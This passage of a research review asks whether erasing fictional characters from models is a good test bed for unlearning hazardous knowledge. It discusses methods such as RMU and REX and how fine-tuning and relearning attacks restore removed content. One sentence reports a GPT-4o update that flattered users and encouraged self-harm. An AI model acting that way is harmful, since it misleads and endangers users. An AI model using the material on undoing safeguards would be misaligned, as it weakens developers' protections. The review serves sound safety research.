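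Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for each broad concept, two for a character and one for an art style. They tested the broad concepts on 4,703 prompts from a public collection, covering seven categories such as violence, self-harm and hate. A detector flagged 35.6% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, 12.2% after ESD and 5.2% with the prototypes. For violence, the figures were 40.1%, 6.3% and 5.8%, so ESD did almost as well as the prototypes. ESD did worst on illegal activity, sexual content and shocking images, with about 16% of pictures flagged in each category.

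They also varied the number of prototypes for sexual and shocking content. Detection of this content fell as the number rose from one to 16, which supports the idea that a single direction doesn't cover a broad concept.

The paper shows that broad concepts need several prototypes, but not that characters are easier to erase. The researchers erased Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Snoopy, but for these characters they report only picture quality and how well the pictures match their prompts. They don't report how often a detector still recognised the characters or whether two prototypes worked better than one.

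Nudity and violence in pictures aren't hazardous knowledge either. People can't learn to make a weapon from a picture of a gunfight, and an ordinary viewer can tell whether a picture shows a gunfight. But violence, like virology, covers too much to list easily in full, so these results are more relevant to the breadth of a hazardous subject than to its danger.

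## What a result on characters implies for hazardous knowledge

The argument for testing on characters assumes that they are easier to remove than hazardous knowledge, since Mario has clearer boundaries than knowledge about pathogens does. A failure with characters should therefore be more informative than a success. A method that can't remove Mario presumably won't remove something harder to find and separate, but a method that removes him may still fail on hazardous knowledge.

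### How much a pass or a failure should change the estimate

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 unlearning methods and 100 of them (10%) would work on hazardous knowledge. Because characters are easier, 95 of those 100 also pass a test with characters. Of the 900 that wouldn't work on hazardous knowledge, 540 (60%) pass too, since a method can often pass just by hiding the character. If a method passes, the probability that it would work on hazardous knowledge is

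$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.6} = \frac{95}{635} \approx 15\%$$

A pass therefore raises the estimate only from 10% to 15%. Of the 365 methods that fail, only 5 would have worked, so a failure lowers the estimate from 10% to about 1.4%.

A failure is this informative only if good methods almost always pass. If 70 of the 100 good methods pass instead of 95, a failure lowers the estimate only to 7.7%, and a developer who discards every method that fails will lose 30 good ones.

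Researchers who test every method with the same settings could reject a good one. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that limits changes to the model's other answers. RMU did much better with small training steps, which made KL Min seem useless, but KL Min did much better when the steps were five times as large.

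Researchers who test a method with only the Harry Potter novels as the forget set could reject it even though it would work on biology. The novels state facts about Harry less directly than a textbook about him would, so a method might do poorly with the novels and well with the textbook.

A harder test can make a pass more informative. Suppose that, of the 540 bad methods that pass, 450 only suppress the character and 90 remove him but fail on a broader subject. If researchers add a retraining attack that exposes all 450 without changing the results for good methods, a pass raises the estimate to 51%. No test on characters can expose the remaining 90, because they do remove characters.

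### Whether characters are easier to remove

Characters may be easier to remove than hazardous knowledge, partly because their names are distinctive. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the invented vocabulary of the Harry Potter novels may have helped their method. A developer removing a novel also has the whole text, whereas a method for removing hazardous knowledge has to generalise from limited samples to an entire subject, as Li and colleagues point out.

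People also have little legitimate need for the characters a developer erases. A method that removes Luigi along with Mario will disappoint some users, whereas one that removes medical knowledge along with hazardous knowledge could lead a doctor to miss a diagnosis.

Barez and colleagues rank removal tasks in a similar order. The effect of specific training examples is the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge learned from many examples. The hardest targets are abilities that combine several kinds of knowledge, and knowledge whose safety depends on context. Mario probably belongs with general knowledge, while much hazardous knowledge belongs in the hardest group.

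But famous characters appear very often in training data, which may make them harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some people had ten times as many biographies as others. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the models forget facts such as where these people worked.

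In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. When the researchers instead gave it the opening of a biography to complete, it kept about 20 points more accuracy for people with many biographies than for the other group. Real facts, such as capital cities, followed a similar pattern in a model with 7 billion weights, where facts that were rare in the training data were easier to remove.

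A subject's connections to other subjects may also affect how hard it is to remove. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) reports that Goldman Sachs was harder to remove from three language models than William Shakespeare, and attributes this to the bank's many links with other knowledge in the models. Two names are weak evidence, but Mario is also linked to many other subjects, including dozens of games, several films and a large supporting cast.

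Some hazardous knowledge is probably much rarer in training data than Mario is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small share of training documents. If so, an obscure laboratory procedure could be easier to remove than Mario, and failing to remove Mario would be weak evidence that the procedure can't be removed. Mario may be a fairer comparison for cybersecurity knowledge, since many programming sites discuss software flaws.

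Narrow targets aren't always easier either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to give lasting protection, while filtering out niche topics does not. Perhaps a model can infer a niche topic from the rest of the field.

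Researchers could allow for these differences by testing characters with different levels of fame. If a method fails only on Mario, the cause may be how often he appears in the training data. If it also fails on a minor character with a distinctive name, that is a worse sign for its use on hazardous knowledge.

### What counts as success

A method that meets a studio's needs can still be useless for stopping a model from helping someone build weapons. Bogen and colleagues explain that American copyright law protects creative expression but not facts or ideas, so a model is allowed to contain facts about Mario. Studios usually care most about what the model draws. Suppressing those pictures may be enough for them, and in some legal settings a developer may only have to make reasonable efforts, even if an occasional picture gets through. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman also has to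 recognise him, so a service may need to keep some knowledge of the character.

When a model's weights are published, suppressing hazardous knowledge isn't enough, because users can switch off filters and retrain the model. A method could therefore be adequate for copyrighted characters but not for hazardous knowledge, even if it leaves the same amount of information behind in both cases. Bogen and colleagues recommend evaluating a method separately for each legal or policy purpose.

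Yoon, Jun and No (2026) go further in *Position* and argue that researchers should stop using "unlearning" for both goals and reserve it for making a model match one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. "Forget how to make bombs" doesn't specify such a set, because someone must first decide whether to include the relevant chemistry. They describe WMDP as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed, whereas *TOFU* compares the model with a retrained one.

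Removing Mario usually isn't unlearning by this definition either. Nintendo would object to a picture of him whether the model had learned from official artwork or from a fan's photograph. With both characters and hazardous knowledge, the developer starts from something the model shouldn't do and has to work out which knowledge to target. This makes characters a closer match for hazardous knowledge than a request to delete one person's records is.

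### Dual-use knowledge

Barez and colleagues point out that details of a software flaw help the people who fix it as well as those who exploit it. A model that has lost these details may also fail to recognise the flaw in code it is checking. Whether an answer is safe depends on who is asking, and changing the weights can't account for that. They therefore see a need for access controls that let a security professional get information a stranger can't.

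*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method that produces two versions of a model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. It adds new experts and trains the router to send hazardous text to them. During this training, hazardous text can change only the router and the new experts, while ordinary text trains the original experts. The developer gives approved users the full model and removes the new experts from the public version.

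Characters pose a mild form of the dual-use problem, because copyright law allows some parodies. Bogen and colleagues note that none of the methods they describe can distinguish a permitted use from an infringing one. Researchers could also use characters to test REX's approach, by giving Nintendo a version of the model that draws Mario and everyone else a version that doesn't.

Removing a character, like removing hazardous knowledge, can also damage related material. Editing the name "Mario" can change how a model draws Luigi, and RMU cut one model's accuracy in virology to about the level of guessing. A method that can't remove Mario without changing Luigi will probably have trouble removing hazardous knowledge without damaging virology. But how much damage to virology is acceptable depends on what doctors and researchers need from the model, which drawings of Luigi can't show.

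### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

A model that has lost a fact may be able to work it out from others. Barez and colleagues argue that a model could reconstruct a way to attack software from basic programming concepts, or find another route to a chemical after losing the first. They give no experiment to support this, and Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has approved. *REDaCT* (2026) also notes that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can reveal or reconstruct forgotten information.

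Most tests with fiction don't check whether a model could use related knowledge to reconstruct what was removed. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises *TOFU* and *MUSE* for overlooking this. But researchers can build such tests from harmless material.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 invented people, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their lives. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model can still state that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, anyone can deduce the removed fact. The developer must therefore remove one of those two facts as well. The paper's recall score measures how many of the facts that must be removed a method actually removes, so removing only the target scores 50% in this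 simplified example.

In tests on four language models, four methods, including Eldan and Russinovich's, could remove a single target fact without much damage. When the goal was to keep that fact from being deduced, the methods either removed too little or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test built from Harry Potter and real-world facts. Its questions require several steps of reasoning, such as eliminating wrong options or working backwards from a false statement. The forgetting score is the percentage fall in accuracy, so a drop from 80% to 20% scores 75.

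After the researchers used task vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 59.0 for direct questions but only 27.6 for questions that require working backwards. The lower score means that much of the knowledge was still usable indirectly. The pattern didn't hold with RMU, where the score was 22.0 for direct questions and 81.3 for questions that involve eliminating options. A high score on elimination questions may mean that the model has become worse at reasoning rather than lost the fact.

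These tests involve only a few steps of deduction. If a model can still easily deduce who Wyatt's mother is after a method is applied, it can probably also still connect short chains of facts about chemistry. Blocking the deduction about Wyatt is much weaker evidence about whether a capable model could plan a long procedure from general knowledge.

### From an answer to a completed task

A studio objects to the picture of Mario itself, but an answer about a pathogen does no harm until somebody acts on it. Bogen and colleagues stress that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control how people use them. Their example is a system that suggests molecules for new drugs but can't establish on its own whether they are safe, which takes laboratory work and human trials. Recognising a dangerous answer may require the same kind of evidence, in which case there is no close equivalent to a detector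 that checks whether a picture shows Mario.

A drawing with a slightly wrong cap is still Mario, but one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure, and this can help a developer who is trying to remove hazardous knowledge. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model describes each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. If unlearning cuts its accuracy to 70% per step, that falls to about 3%. Partial forgetting could therefore stop a beginner who relies entirely on the model. It would do less to stop experts, who are the most able to cause harm, because they would notice some of the mistakes and look up the right steps.

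### Single leaks and determined attackers

Nintendo can tolerate an occasional picture of Mario more easily than a biosecurity agency can tolerate occasional instructions for a weapon. To be 95% confident that a model leaks less than once in 10,000 attempts, researchers need about 30,000 attempts without a leak. For Mario, a program can generate that many pictures and flag some for people to check, whereas specialists would have to read the answers about biology.

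Mistakes in a published model are also permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because anyone can download the weights. The model had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

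Still, a leaked picture of a character is complete, whereas a leaked answer about weapons may contain only one step of many. The danger depends on how often somebody can assemble a useful set of answers, which a leak rate for single prompts doesn't measure.

Someone who wants a weapon may also try harder than someone who wants a picture of Mario. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make this harder.

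Researchers can imitate this persistence with characters, because they can publish their attacks and invite others to improve them. Their task may even be easier than a real attacker's. Most people know what Mario looks like, and pictures of him for textual inversion or retraining are easy to find. A beginner seeking hazardous knowledge may lack suitable documents and may not be able to tell whether the recovered answer is right. A removal method could therefore look weaker when tested on Mario than it would be against that beginner, which is another reason a failure with characters isn't conclusive.

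### Larger and newer models

Much of the evidence on characters comes from old image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Jin and colleagues tested the removal of hazardous knowledge from newer models, including a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, and found that it could still be largely reversed. RMU cut the model's WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised it to 78.3%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

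REX held up better. Its score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% after the same fine-tuning, still below the score from always choosing the longest answer. But the test used ordinary fine-tuning, not a deliberate attempt to restore the missing knowledge.

The effect of model size is less clear. Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the biographies after gradient ascent had stopped them from answering questions, whereas Wu and colleagues found that unlearning worked better on larger models. The two groups measured different things, and the largest invented-biography model that Krishnan and colleagues tested had only 210 million weights, so neither result is a good guide to how well a method will work on a much larger model.

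### What carries over from characters

Test designs carry over best, because researchers can develop a test on harmless material and then replace the content:

| Test with a character | Equivalent test with hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|
| Describe Mario without naming him | Describe a pathogen or technique without naming it |
| Check drawings of Luigi | Check answers about ordinary virology |
| Fine-tune on unrelated pictures, then ask for Mario | Fine-tune on ordinary text, then ask about the hazardous subject |
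| Retrain on some facts about the novels and test others | Retrain on some forgotten biology facts and test others |
| Try the same attack on a model that never learned the character | Try the same attack on a model trained on filtered data |

Removal methods also fail in fairly similar ways on characters and hazardous knowledge. Both kinds of content have come back after further training, including training on material that didn't contain them. In both cases, removing the target has damaged related knowledge, and models have produced gibberish that a simple test would count as forgetting. A developer who sees one of these problems after removing Mario has good reason to check for it when removing virology knowledge.

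Success rates on characters are a poor guide to success rates on hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent almost stopped a model from copying the first Harry Potter novel, but a version of it barely lowered another model's WMDP biology score. Rates differ even between characters, and SAE-Audit recovered Stormtrooper far more often than Pikachu. A developer therefore can't use a 2% recovery rate for Mario as an estimate for pathogens, or assume that the method that scores best on characters will also score best on biology.

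### Stand-ins that would fit better

Invented facts have clear boundaries and make a reference model possible, but researchers usually add them by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks that their models had learned in original training with invented ones added later. In the comparison they plotted, the models lost most of the invented material during the first pass through the forget set, and the real material much more slowly.

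They also give a theoretical reason for the difference. A developer can remove fine-tuned facts at no cost by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning, but no such earlier version exists for knowledge from the original training. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score for the target has to fall. Under the assumptions of their proof, the score for other knowledge then falls by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

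where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants. The first term grows with the square of $\gamma$, so requiring twice as much forgetting makes it four times as large. The proof assumes that the target and the other knowledge are connected, so it can't show how strong that connection is in a real model.

Invented facts also have to be hard to guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained without some of the fictional authors in *TOFU* still correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about them. The model may have picked up patterns from similar authors. A random date or serial number would be much harder to guess than an author's favourite genre.

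A better design would put the invented facts into the original training data, as Krishnan and colleagues did with their biographies. Researchers could make some facts rare and others common, link them with rules like those in the family test, and train a second model without the invented facts. This would test both rarity and rebuilding in one experiment, although training two large models from scratch would be expensive.

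Invented facts still don't resemble a scientific field. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They filtered medical content out of the training data while trying to keep biology intact, then tested the models with medical exams and common health questions that required written answers. Medicine overlaps with biology much as bioweapons overlap with virology, and researchers can publish every question and answer.

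Others could use the same division to test unlearning. They could remove medical knowledge from a finished model and compare the result with a model trained on the filtered data, before and after retraining. Medicine is probably much more common in training data than the details of a weapon, so it may be harder to remove. A small medical specialty might be a closer match to weapon details.

Exams and written answers still don't show whether a person can complete a task. Researchers could test this directly with a harmless practical skill, such as making cheese. They could remove knowledge of cheesemaking from one copy of a model while trying to keep its knowledge of general cooking and microbiology. They could then give beginners either that copy or the original and count how many make a good cheese. They could also ask experienced cheesemakers to try to recover the missing knowledge from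 the altered copy, and publish whatever worked.
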